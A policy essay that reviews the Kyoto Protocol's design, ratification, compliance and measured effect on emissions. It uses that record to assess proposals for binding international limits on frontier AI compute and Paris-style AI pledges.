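# The Kyoto Protocol as a precedent for binding international AI agreements

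## What the Kyoto Protocol required and what it achieved

The Kyoto Protocol is a climate treaty that governments adopted in Kyoto, Japan, in December 1997. It set legally binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries for the years 2008 to 2012. The United States, then the world's largest emitter, never joined. People who propose international agreements on artificial intelligence cite the treaty as a model for binding limits, as a warning against them, or as proof that such limits need stronger penalties. Each use relies on assumptions about what the treaty required and achieved, and some of those assumptions are wrong.

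### The targets and who chose them

The protocol grew out of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992, a general treaty that set the goal of preventing dangerous human interference with the climate and created institutions to pursue it. Annex I of the convention lists the industrialised countries together with Russia, Ukraine and other states of the former Soviet bloc. All other members, including China and India, are non-Annex I countries. The convention asked developed countries to aim to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000. *Climate Change and the Law* (Wold, Hunter and Powers 2013) explains that when members reviewed this aim in Berlin in 1995, it was too weak to stabilise the atmosphere at a safe level, and few developed countries were going to come close to meeting it.

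Governments responded with the Berlin Mandate, in which they agreed to negotiate stronger commitments for Annex I countries and add none for other countries. That exemption later became the main American objection to the treaty.

*The Kyoto Protocol* required Annex I countries to limit their emissions of six greenhouse gases, with the aim of cutting their combined emissions by at least 5% from 1990 levels over the five years from 2008 to 2012. Its Annex B, which covers almost the same countries as Annex I, lists each country's target as a percentage of its base-year emissions. The targets were 92% for the European Community, 93% for the United States, 94% for Japan and Canada, 100% for Russia and Ukraine, 108% for Australia and 110% for Iceland. These were binding targets, meaning limits that a treaty obliges a state to meet under international law, whether or not a breach carries a penalty.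 A country's total allowance, called its "assigned amount", was its 1990 emissions multiplied by its percentage and then by five. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had a target of 92% could therefore emit 460 million tonnes over the period, divided among the years however it chose.

Nobody imposed the Kyoto targets on governments, although writers on climate policy usually call this design "top-down" and contrast it with the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which states set their own targets. Depledge (2022) examined the negotiating record in *The "top-down" Kyoto Protocol?* and found the label, when left unexplained, misleading to the point of caricature. Negotiators spent two years on possible formulas without settling on one. Norway and Iceland wanted to tie targets to emissions per head and per unit of GDP, and Australia wanted to tie them to population growth and the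 fossil fuel content of exports. In the final week the chairman, the Argentine diplomat Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, drew up a list of targets based on what each government had already offered or hinted at. Governments then changed their own entries. Australia went from 5% above 1990 levels in the chairman's draft to 8% above, Russia from a 5% cut to no cut, and the United States from a 5% cut to a 7% cut. At the very end, according to Allan, in *Politicization Conflicts in Global Climate Governance*, Annex I negotiators wrote their targets on paper and handed them to the secretariat, which compiled them without further discussion.

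The chairman's list did put some pressure on governments, so calling the targets "freely chosen" would also be an overstatement. But no country left Kyoto with a target it had not accepted, and the treaty's amendment rules forbade changing a country's target without its written consent. The label fits the treaty's legal form better than the bargaining, because once a government had picked its target, it became legally binding under common accounting rules. Depledge attributes the caricature partly to confusing process with substance, and partly to a wish to make the Paris Agreement look more legitimate by contrast.

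Countries did not have to make all their cuts at home. Through emissions trading, one Annex B country could sell part of its assigned amount to another. Through joint implementation, a country could earn credits from a project that cut emissions in another Annex I country. The Clean Development Mechanism gave credits for projects in developing countries, which had no caps. Under the protocol, trading should be "supplemental" to domestic action, but the text sets no numerical limit. A country that emitted less than its allowance could also carry the difference over to the next period.

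The trading rules mattered most for the former Soviet bloc. Russia and Ukraine had targets equal to their emissions in 1990, the year before the Soviet Union broke up. By the time of the Kyoto conference, industrial collapse had already taken their emissions far below that level. Their governments could sell the surplus allowances, which negotiators called "hot air", without having done anything to earn them.

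### Entry into force without the United States

Signing a treaty does not bind a state to its terms until the state ratifies it, which under the US Constitution's treaty procedure requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate. In July 1997, before the Kyoto conference opened, the Senate passed the Byrd–Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0. The resolution declared that the United States should not sign any agreement that limited Annex I emissions without also setting specific, scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same period, or any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution had no legal force, but 95 senators had voted against the kind of treaty that the Berlin Mandate called for, and ratification would need 67 votes if all hundred senators were present.

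The demand for developing-country commitments reflected a worry about free-riding, which means benefiting from other states' restraint without sharing its cost. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, so China would gain from American cuts whether or not it cut its own emissions.

American negotiators went ahead anyway, accepting a 7% cut after proposing a return to 1990 levels. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change* attributes this to institutional limits, since the administration could not ratify the protocol over Senate opposition. Depledge asks why the administration agreed in Kyoto to something the Senate would so clearly refuse, but leaves the question open.

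President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001, objecting that it exempted China and India and would harm the US economy. These objections matched the Senate's two conditions. In June he also called the targets "arbitrary and not based upon science", as quoted by Depledge. This criticism has some merit, given how governments had arrived at the targets, although American negotiators had accepted the US target.

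The refusal nearly kept the treaty from taking effect for everyone else, because of its entry-into-force threshold, the number or weight of ratifications that a treaty needs before it binds anyone. Kyoto needed ratification by 55 parties to the convention, including Annex I countries that together accounted for at least 55% of Annex I carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Finding 55 parties was easy, but the emissions requirement was harder to meet. According to the table of 1990 emissions that the UNFCCC secretariat compiled for this purpose, the United States accounted for 36.1% of the Annex I total, Russia for 17.4%, Japan for 8.5% and Germany for 7.4%.

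Without the United States, the other Annex I countries accounted for 63.9% of the group's emissions, only 8.9 points above the 55% threshold. Countries responsible for 86% of those remaining emissions therefore had to ratify. Russia could block the protocol by itself, because without it the share fell to 46.5%. Japan could not quite do so alone, since losing its 8.5% would have left 55.4%, but it gained a veto when Australia, with 2.1%, also stayed out (Australia ratified only in late 2007). Japan and most of the EU ratified in 2002, and after that entry into force depended on Russia.

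Russia did not ratify the protocol until November 2004. Allan writes that the EU worked to secure its ratification by using Russia's wish to join the World Trade Organization as leverage. Russia also had surplus allowances to sell, though the American exit had removed the most likely large buyer. The protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after the Kyoto conference and less than three years before the target period began. A weighted threshold protects early ratifiers from carrying the burden alone, but when the largest emitter refuses to ratify, the next largest can demand concessions in return for ratifying.

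### Penalties and exits

The protocol contains no penalty for missing a target. Article 18 left the procedures to be worked out later, and the parties agreed on them at Marrakesh in 2001 and confirmed them after the protocol entered into force. They set up a compliance committee with a facilitative branch to give advice and an enforcement branch to rule on breaches. A country whose emissions exceeded its assigned amount had 100 days after the final review to buy enough credits to cover the excess. If it failed, the enforcement branch would suspend its right to sell allowances, require a plan for returning to compliance, and deduct 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every tonne of excess.

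If the country with an assigned amount of 460 million tonnes emits 480 million and buys no allowances, it exceeds its limit by 20 million tonnes. On paper, it then loses 26 million tonnes from its allowance for the following period, which is the excess plus a 30% penalty. A next allowance of 440 million tonnes would therefore fall to 414 million.

A country could escape the deduction because it helped set its own allowance for the next period. New targets required an amendment to Annex B, and no amendment could change a country's target without its written consent. A government expecting a deduction of 26 million tonnes could hold out for an allowance of 466 million instead of 440 million, which would cancel the penalty. It could also refuse a new target, which would leave nothing to deduct from. The penalty also had a weak legal basis. Article 18 required an amendment to the protocol for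 any procedure "entailing binding consequences", but the parties adopted theirs by an ordinary decision. Even an amendment would have bound only the countries that accepted it.

Enforcement did work in one respect. In 2008 the enforcement branch barred Greece from the trading mechanisms for several months because its national system for measuring emissions had defects, and Greece fixed the system. The sanction was immediate and took away market access that Greece already had.

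A government could avoid a sanction more simply by withdrawing from the protocol. Article 27 allowed any party to do so on one year's notice, once the protocol had been in force for that party for three years. Canada's target was 6% below 1990 emissions, and it was heading well above that. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced the withdrawal, put the cost of buying enough credits to comply at about C$14 billion, and argued that the treaty could not work without the United States and China. Canada broke no rule by leaving and faced no penalty. Its withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the target period ended and years before the final accounts on which any ruling would have depended.

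The second target period fared worse than the first. In December 2012 the parties adopted the Doha Amendment, which called for emissions to be 18% below 1990 levels between 2013 and 2020. Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined to take on new targets. The amendment needed acceptance by three quarters of the parties and entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

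### Compliance and effect

All 36 countries that took part in the Kyoto Protocol to the end of its first commitment period complied with it, although common summaries say that many members missed their targets. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) shows this using the final emissions and trading data, which became available only at the end of 2015. Nine of the 36 emitted more than their assigned amounts: Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. Their combined excess was about 1% of the emissions under the cap, and all nine covered it through the trading mechanisms, as the treaty allowed. Kyoto's failures were in participation: of the 38 countries with targets, the United States never joined and Canada left.

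Compliance, however, does not show that a treaty was effective, meaning that it changed what would otherwise have happened. Russia complied because its economy had collapsed. Shishlov and colleagues calculate that the parties beat their collective target by 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, of which 2.2 billion came from the surplus allowances known as hot air. American and Canadian participation would have cut the margin by a net 1 billion. Shishlov and colleagues point out that neither factor alone would have turned the collective result into a miss, but subtracting both leaves a shortfall of 0.8 billion tonnes a year.

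Measuring Kyoto's effect requires estimating what emissions would have been without it. One crude way is to compare actual emissions with old forecasts. Grubb, a professor of energy and climate policy at University College London, notes that emissions in the EU and Japan in 2008 to 2012 were at least 20% lower than the central projections made after the treaty's adoption, at a cost to the EU of less than 0.1% of GDP. That cost is strikingly low, but the gap in emissions is weak evidence of the treaty's effect, because no forecaster in the late 1990s had allowed for the deep recession of those years.

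Economists have tried to estimate Kyoto's effect by comparing countries with and without targets. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, estimate that a Kyoto commitment reduced domestic emissions by about 7%. In an earlier draft of the paper, Aichele and Felbermayr (2011) describe how they compared average emissions in 1997 to 2000, before most ratifications, with the average for 2004 to 2007 in 40 countries that produce over 80% of world emissions. Countries that were going to cut emissions anyway may have been more willing to ratify, which would make Kyoto look more effective than it was. To address this, they used membership of the International Criminal Court as a stand-in for Kyoto commitment. Governments that joined the court also tended to accept Kyoto targets, and joining it should have no effect of its own on emissions.

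Almer and Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, found very little evidence that the protocol reduced emissions. They object that emissions in countries without targets were already growing faster before Kyoto, so earlier studies that used those countries as the baseline would attribute to the treaty a gap that was already widening. In a draft of the study, Almer and Winkler (2015) instead compared each of 15 Western countries with targets to a "synthetic" twin, a weighted blend of places without targets (richer developing countries in one version, US states in another). They chose the weights so that the twin's emissions matched the real country's as closely as possible before ratification, and treated any later gap as the estimated effect. Canada's emissions ended up between 5% below and 13% above those of its twins, depending on the year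 and the version. The only statistically significant reduction in any of the 15 countries was 12%, in Belgium in 2005. Several countries, including Finland and Spain, emitted significantly more than their twins.

This is a serious challenge to the 7% figure, but the test is hard to pass. A country passes only if its gap, relative to how well its twin had fitted beforehand, is larger than that of all 19 comparison places, which had no target. Portugal's emissions were 17% below its twin's in three separate years and it still did not pass, so the test could easily miss an effect of 7%. Some of the gaps are also implausibly large. In one version, Austria's emissions in 2010 are 53% above its twin's, probably because the twin was no longer a good guide by then. However, most of the estimates put real emissions above the twins', which does count against the treaty.

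Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a related method that estimates the effect for all the ratifying countries together, and found emissions about 7% below those expected without the treaty. Studying the countries as a group makes sense because the treaty did not require each of them to cut emissions. The EU divided its joint 8% cut so unevenly that Luxembourg had to reduce emissions by 28% while Portugal could increase them by 27%. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, estimate that the EU's carbon market, which linked to Kyoto's credit system, reduced emissions over 2008–2016 by 3.8%, almost half of what EU governments had promised under Kyoto. The most reasonable reading of these results seems to be a modest domestic reduction, well under a tenth, though Almer and Winkler's doubts about the baseline mean there may have been no reduction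 at all.

Domestic reductions can be offset by leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to places that the restriction does not cover. For example, a country that closes a steelworks and imports the same steel cuts its own emissions but not the world's. Aichele and Felbermayr therefore also measured each country's carbon footprint, meaning the emissions caused by everything its residents consume and invest in, including imports. Kyoto commitments did not lower footprints. Imported emissions rose by about 14 percentage points relative to domestic ones, and they conclude that the protocol had at best no effect on world emissions.

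The evidence that carbon imports cancelled out the 7% domestic saving is weaker than the evidence for the saving itself. Most countries ratified in 2002, which was also China's first full year in the World Trade Organization, and Chinese exports would have surged into Europe and Japan with or without a climate treaty. The comparison group includes the United States, which also bought heavily from China, so the study's design partly addresses this problem. The same two economists had earlier reported on VoxEU that extra carbon imports offset about 40% of domestic savings rather than all of them. Their footprint data also end in 2007, a year before the targets took effect, so they cover only the period when governments were preparing to comply.

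## The case for binding AI limits with a cost for staying out

The United States stayed out of Kyoto and Canada withdrew from it, and neither was penalized. Some economists blame the treaty's failure on this lack of penalties rather than on its binding targets. If they are right, a treaty could bind states to limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, as long as states were penalized for staying out.

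### Barrett's argument

The economist Scott Barrett (2008) gives the fullest version of the climate argument in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*. He starts from free-riding, which gives a country little reason to cut emissions alone, so unilateral promises have a poor record. A 1988 conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in global carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to make that cut at home, and none of them did.

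Barrett argues that a treaty can solve the problem only if it at the same time attracts broad participation, makes members comply, and requires large cuts. One or two of these are easy to achieve. Almost every country joined the 1992 climate convention and complied with it perfectly, because it did not require anyone to cut emissions.

Barrett's next premise is that fixing one requirement tends to weaken another. After the United States rejected Kyoto, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and land as a condition of ratifying. Granting it kept both countries in the treaty but weakened the emissions cuts. Tougher penalties could likewise lead governments to negotiate looser targets.

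The last premise is that someone other than the offender must impose the penalty, and must want to. Kyoto's main penalty was a deduction from an allowance that the offender had to approve. Trade law lets other countries impose the penalty. When the United States kept steel tariffs that the World Trade Organization had ruled illegal, the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus, and President Bush dropped the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. Kyoto members could suspend an offender's right to trade allowances, but suspending a large seller would raise prices for buyers who had obeyed the rules, so Barrett doubted that members would do it. Greece did lose its trading rights for a time, but it was too small to show whether members would suspend a large seller.

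Barrett concluded that tighter targets alone would achieve little. The final accounts support the argument about participation better than the one about compliance. In 2008 Japan, New Zealand and Spain all seemed at risk of missing their targets, but all three complied.

### The Montreal Protocol as the contrasting case

Barrett's model of a treaty that works is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its trade rules, set out in UNEP's *Article 4*, required members to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-members starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing a meeting of the parties that it kept to the same limits.

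According to Barrett, members never had to impose these restrictions because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because members stood to gain from carrying it out, since a ban on trade with outsiders would stop production from moving to non-member countries. The treaty also offered rewards. Developing countries received easier initial limits, and rich countries paid the developing countries' compliance costs through a fund that had collected $2.27 billion by July 2007.

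Montreal's success has a rival explanation. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, points out that protecting the ozone layer was worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone, so it did not need to be threatened. Barrett accepts that conditions were unusually favourable. Ozone loss would have caused many deaths from skin cancer, substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made the old chemicals were best placed to sell the new ones. Montreal's success therefore does not show that a trade ban would have brought the United States into Kyoto.

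The Kigali Amendment of 2016 is closer evidence because it extends the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Barrett, Kaufman and Stiglitz (2024) note in *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* that the amendment contains a trade measure and still won strong bipartisan support in the US Senate. The Senate approved it 69 to 27 in 2022. But American chemical companies again had substitutes to sell and lobbied for ratification, so the trade measure may not explain much of that support.

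Barrett's article proposes separate treaties for particular gases and industries, each with its own means of enforcement, rather than adding broad trade sanctions to Kyoto. Punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe, and a country that considers a penalty illegitimate may retaliate. In 2024 Barrett and colleagues gave the example of an aluminium treaty whose members would adopt a cleaner process and import aluminium only from one another. A treaty on training frontier AI would be similarly narrow, since it would cover one activity that depends on one kind of hardware.

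### What AI proposals take from climate and from arms control

In *After Paris*, written after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Perlo (2025) applies the Kyoto record to AI. Perlo argues that Kyoto's negotiators were too optimistic about what politicians at home would ratify, especially with China exempt, and urges governments to begin serious talks on binding, enforceable AI agreements before scientists agree about the risks. This is good advice on timing, but it leaves open how to make staying out costly. A treaty could follow the Montreal Protocol's example by reserving access to members' markets for companies from member countries.

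More detailed proposals mostly borrow from arms control. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* revives a 2021 idea for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states use nuclear energy if they agree not to build weapons with it. The longest draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers expect that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the START nuclear treaties and the 1922 Washington naval treaty among its precedents, but no climate treaty.

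*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty that would cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. The cap is low enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to move it into a monitored facility. Inspectors would check how the chips were being used, and the United States and China would also run their own intelligence checks.

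Under the draft agreement, countries that stay out would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack its facilities by cyber or military means. The chip ban resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, although the draft's first article makes no exception for outsiders who respect the limits. Neither Montreal nor Kyoto provides for the use of force.

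Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a milder "conditional" treaty. Developers could exceed its compute threshold if they passed audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development that it judged too risky. Scholefield and colleagues found that thresholds in other proposals ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Kyoto's negotiators resolved a similar disagreement by letting governments choose their own emissions targets. That would not work for a cap on dangerous training runs, because the most permissive state would set the effective limit.

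The proposals also differ on how a state could leave. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, as Kyoto did, but the other members could use that year to make sure the departing state did not keep the means to build superintelligence. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends only four months. Finke reasons that members need to be able to react if an outsider suddenly acquires enough chips to match them, and that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. States may also be more willing to join if they can leave.

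Finke examined the exit terms of eight earlier arrangements, including the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties, and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. The paper recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would specify when AI development could safely resume.

Barrett's argument raises doubts about both sets of exit terms. Finke assumes that members could not shut down one another's chips, so a state that broke the agreement would mainly lose reputation. That risk did not keep Canada in Kyoto. MIRI's terms would formally impose severe penalties for leaving, but a government that had decided to leave would have little reason to surrender its data centres, and the other members would have to use force or let it go.

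Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes an AI version of Kyoto's emissions trading, which would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs and let developers trade permits to use it. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier. With a multiplier of 0.8, for example, a run of 100 units would need 80 permits, and with 1.5 it would need 150, so developers could save money by improving safety. Christoph acknowledges that developers might split up their runs to stay below the threshold. A deeper problem is that trading suits harms that depend on a total, such as warming, whereas a single training run might produce a catastrophically dangerous system, so a permit market would still need a limit on individual runs.

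### Applying Kyoto's threshold to computing power

Suppose an AI treaty needed ratification by countries with at least 55% of the world's AI computing power. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to put the American share of compute acquired since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, including chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries.

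| Who stays out | Share that could still ratify | Could the treaty reach 55%? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 28% | No |
| China | 90% | Yes |
| Everyone except the United States and China | 82% | Yes |
| Everyone except the United States | 72% | Yes |

Under Kyoto, the other countries could barely reach the threshold without the United States. Under the AI treaty, the United States would have a veto, but the rest of the world combined would not. The treaty could take effect without China, as long as enough small states ratified to meet Kyoto's other condition, a minimum of 55 parties.

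Other ways of counting give the same result. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. By location, Epoch AI put the American share of large computing clusters at about three quarters in May 2025 and China's at 15%. By ownership, it estimated that Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips.

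A treaty without China would achieve little. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. A threshold based on countries' weight would have to be above 90% to make China's ratification necessary, and other countries could then also block the treaty by acting together. Naming the states that must ratify would be simpler. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states, and it entered into force in 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature. A long list is riskier. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty named 44 states that must ratify, and it has never entered into force.

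Installed computing power is also a poor guide to whose cooperation matters. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026). TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A ban on selling chips to countries outside the treaty could not work without Taiwan and the Netherlands, but the treaty could reach its threshold without either.

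The shares would also soon be out of date. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, chips sold by the end of 2026 would provide less than 3% of the computing power of all chips sold by the end of 2030.

Kyoto's split between Annex I and other countries exempted China in 1997. An AI treaty that copied the split and exempted China again would also leave out America's closest competitor and revive the Senate's old objection in a stronger form. Perlo notes that the House of Representatives voted unanimously in 2023 for a bill rejecting China's status as a developing country.

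Exempting countries with little AI would invite leakage, even though a cap would forbid almost nothing that they currently do. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Gulf states using energy and capital to attract data centre developers, who would have one more reason to go there if the Gulf were exempt. The Montreal Protocol's approach of common final limits and help for poorer members would suit AI better than exemptions. Scher and colleagues suggest that such help could include access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

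### Where AI differs from emissions

AI limits would be easier to monitor than emission limits because fewer actors matter. Every country has cars, farms and power stations, whereas Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* that just over 60 very large AI data centres were in operation or under construction in July 2026. Inspectors could visit all of them, but would need to check other sites too, because these account for only about 27% of deployed AI compute.

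American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, offer a partial test of whether a chip ban would hold. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled through 2025 is equivalent to 660,000 H100s, or roughly a third of China's compute. Malaysia appears to be one route, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from there in 2024–25 while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Despite the smuggling, the controls have helped to hold China to about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and a treaty that included China would remove the smugglers' largest known customer.

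A chip ban would put little pressure on the United States, however, and the American refusal did the most damage to Kyoto. American companies design most of the leading chips and own most of those already made. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle cut off new supplies, but both depend on the United States for their security. Barrett's remedy therefore works against almost every possible holdout except the United States, which has the veto and would have to want the treaty for its own reasons.

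Military rivalry makes that less likely. A country outside a climate treaty benefits from other countries' cuts, but a country that kept developing AI while its rivals stopped might also gain power over them. The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (act65, 2025) models this as a game between two states. Each state's preferences, from best to worst, are racing alone, mutual restraint, both racing, and restraint alone, so racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Climate change begins with the same incentives, but mounting damage makes cooperation more attractive. The post argues that this may not happen with AI, because the first state to build superintelligence could gain a permanent lead.

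This ranking assumes that the winner would control what it built. If racing would probably end in a loss of control, racing while the other state holds back becomes worse than mutual restraint, and each state would hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same. A treaty would then depend more on inspections than on punishment. Better evidence about whether developers can control advanced systems could therefore help a treaty more than a stronger penalty clause.

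Algorithmic progress is the difference from Kyoto that is hardest to design a treaty around. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming however old the treaty is, but the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls about threefold each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Kyoto took seven years to enter into force. If an AI treaty took as long, its compute cap would by then permit systems that would have required about 2,000 times the cap when it was negotiated. Monitoring would also become harder, because the 16-chip limit would have to fall below a single H100 within three years to catch the same capabilities.

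MIRI's draft would restrict research into more efficient algorithms and let a technical body revise the thresholds without a new treaty. The research restrictions would require governments to keep track of thousands or tens of thousands of specialists, a much greater intrusion than anything in Kyoto. But some power to revise the limits quickly seems unavoidable, because under Kyoto's amendment rules any member could have kept an outdated cap.

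### How the United States could join

The Senate might refuse an AI treaty as it refused Kyoto, but the United States has other ways to enter binding international agreements. It joined the World Trade Organization through a congressional-executive agreement, which needs ordinary majorities in both houses. Congress also approved the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on missile launchers by joint resolution. The president can make some commitments alone through an executive agreement, relying on existing law and presidential powers.

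These routes make approval easier, but obstacles remain. No senator voted against the 1997 resolution, so Kyoto would also have failed under a simple majority. An agreement by the president alone would be a weak basis for a compute cap, because stopping American companies from training larger models would probably need new legislation. US arms-control law also requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any commitment that limits American armaments in a militarily significant way, and opponents would surely argue that this covers frontier AI. The next president could also abandon an executive agreement, as happened with Paris.

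In late 2026 the US government opposed binding limits. Bloomberg reported that President Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Reuters reported that earlier that month he had accepted the idea of guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. The Senate had set a similar condition before Kyoto.

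## The case for national pledges under review

If the United States will not accept binding limits on AI, one alternative is an agreement without them. Supporters believe that Kyoto's negotiated targets drove away the countries that mattered most. They would rather copy the pledge-and-review system of the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which each state sets its own target and the others examine its progress, but nobody penalises a state for missing its target.

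The history of Kyoto only partly supports the case for national pledges. The US Senate's main complaint was that China and other developing countries had no targets, not that the American target was binding. The Paris Agreement made targets voluntary, but it also asked every country for one. Either change could explain why so many more countries took on targets.

### How the Paris Agreement works

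The Paris Agreement gives its parties a few binding duties, most of them procedural. Each party must submit a pledge to limit its emissions, called a "nationally determined contribution", and replace it every five years with one that goes further. It must also report its emissions and its progress, and technical experts review the reports. A committee can follow up with governments that fail to submit a pledge or a report, but it cannot punish them.

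A party must take domestic measures aimed at achieving its pledge, but it does not have to succeed. This distinction made American membership possible. On the last day of the Paris conference, US officials noticed that the final draft said developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide emission targets, where they had expected "should". They refused to accept the text until the word was changed back, because a binding target would probably have needed the Senate's consent. President Obama then joined by executive agreement.

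Every five years the parties also hold a "global stocktake" to compare their combined progress with the agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. The first stocktake ended in 2023, in time to inform the pledges due in 2025. Stocktakes assess the parties only as a group, so pressure on a particular government has to come from the expert reviews, other governments and campaigners.

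In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion that narrowed governments' freedom to choose their own climate pledges. The court said that each party's pledge must reflect its highest possible ambition, that the pledges together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and that governments must make serious efforts to carry them out. It also said that general international law obliges every state to prevent significant harm to the climate, whether or not it belongs to a climate treaty. Amnesty International's *US withdrawal from landmark Paris Climate Agreement* (2026) cites the opinion as confirmation that the United States still has climate obligations. But advisory opinions are not binding, and other countries would find it hard to sue the United States because it stopped accepting the court's general jurisdiction in the 1980s.

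### Proposals for an AI version

The most detailed proposal comes from Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister. In her Project Syndicate essay *What AI Governance Demands* (reprinted in Pearls and Irritations as *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*), Palacio (2026) praises the Paris Agreement for its voluntary commitments, regular updates, reliable measurement and broad participation. She would add testing and verification from nuclear arms control, because AI rivals trust each other little. Her proposed AI agreement would define frontier models, set thresholds for closer scrutiny, require incident reports and provide for independent testing of dangerous systems.

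Palacio does not specify what a single country would submit. Judging by the list, a government could pledge to require outside tests of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, to report serious incidents within a fixed number of days, and to make developers protect their model weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy) to a stated standard. Its next pledge would lower the threshold or shorten the deadline. Palacio assigns the review to technical bodies that understand the technology and to political bodies "capable of imposing consequences when commitments are ignored".

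The Paris Agreement has no bodies of the second kind. An agreement with mandatory reporting and consequences for breaches is closer to the binding treaties this approach is meant to avoid. Palacio does not explain why the United States or China would accept such an agreement.

Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* follows the Paris Agreement more closely and is more doubtful about it. The article agrees that negotiated targets probably kept the United States out of Kyoto, but concedes that states can promise too little under Paris and may avoid criticising others for fear of drawing attention to their own failures. It values a broad AI agreement partly as a symbol that diplomacy is still possible.

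*Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement*, a 2026 abstract published by the National University of Singapore's law faculty, argues that imposed goals do not increase participation, but that complete freedom to set goals does not produce results. It proposes separate layers of rules for different domains of AI, phased in over time, with allowances and technical help for developing countries.

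All three proposals need some way to compare pledges. Climate reviewers can convert most pledges into tonnes of emissions, add them up and estimate the resulting warming. AI reviewers could count how many governments require outside testing, but they could not add up the pledges to find out how much risk was left.

### Why pledges tend to be shallow

Suppose ten identical states can each restrain some harmful activity. A state that restrains itself by *x* units brings a benefit of *x* to each of the ten, including itself, but it alone bears a loss of *x*²/2. Acting alone, it stops at 1 unit, because it would lose more than 1 from the next unit and gain only 1. But that unit would bring a benefit of 10 to the group, so the states would do best together if each chose 10 units.

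If every state chooses 1 unit, each ends up with 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. If every state chooses 10 units, each ends up with 100 − 50 = 50. But if the other nine choose 10, a state that drops back to 1 gets 91 − 0.5 = 90.5. A government that sets its own pledge, with no penalty and no bargain tying it to other pledges, will therefore pledge close to 1. It may well keep this pledge, since it would have done about as much anyway.

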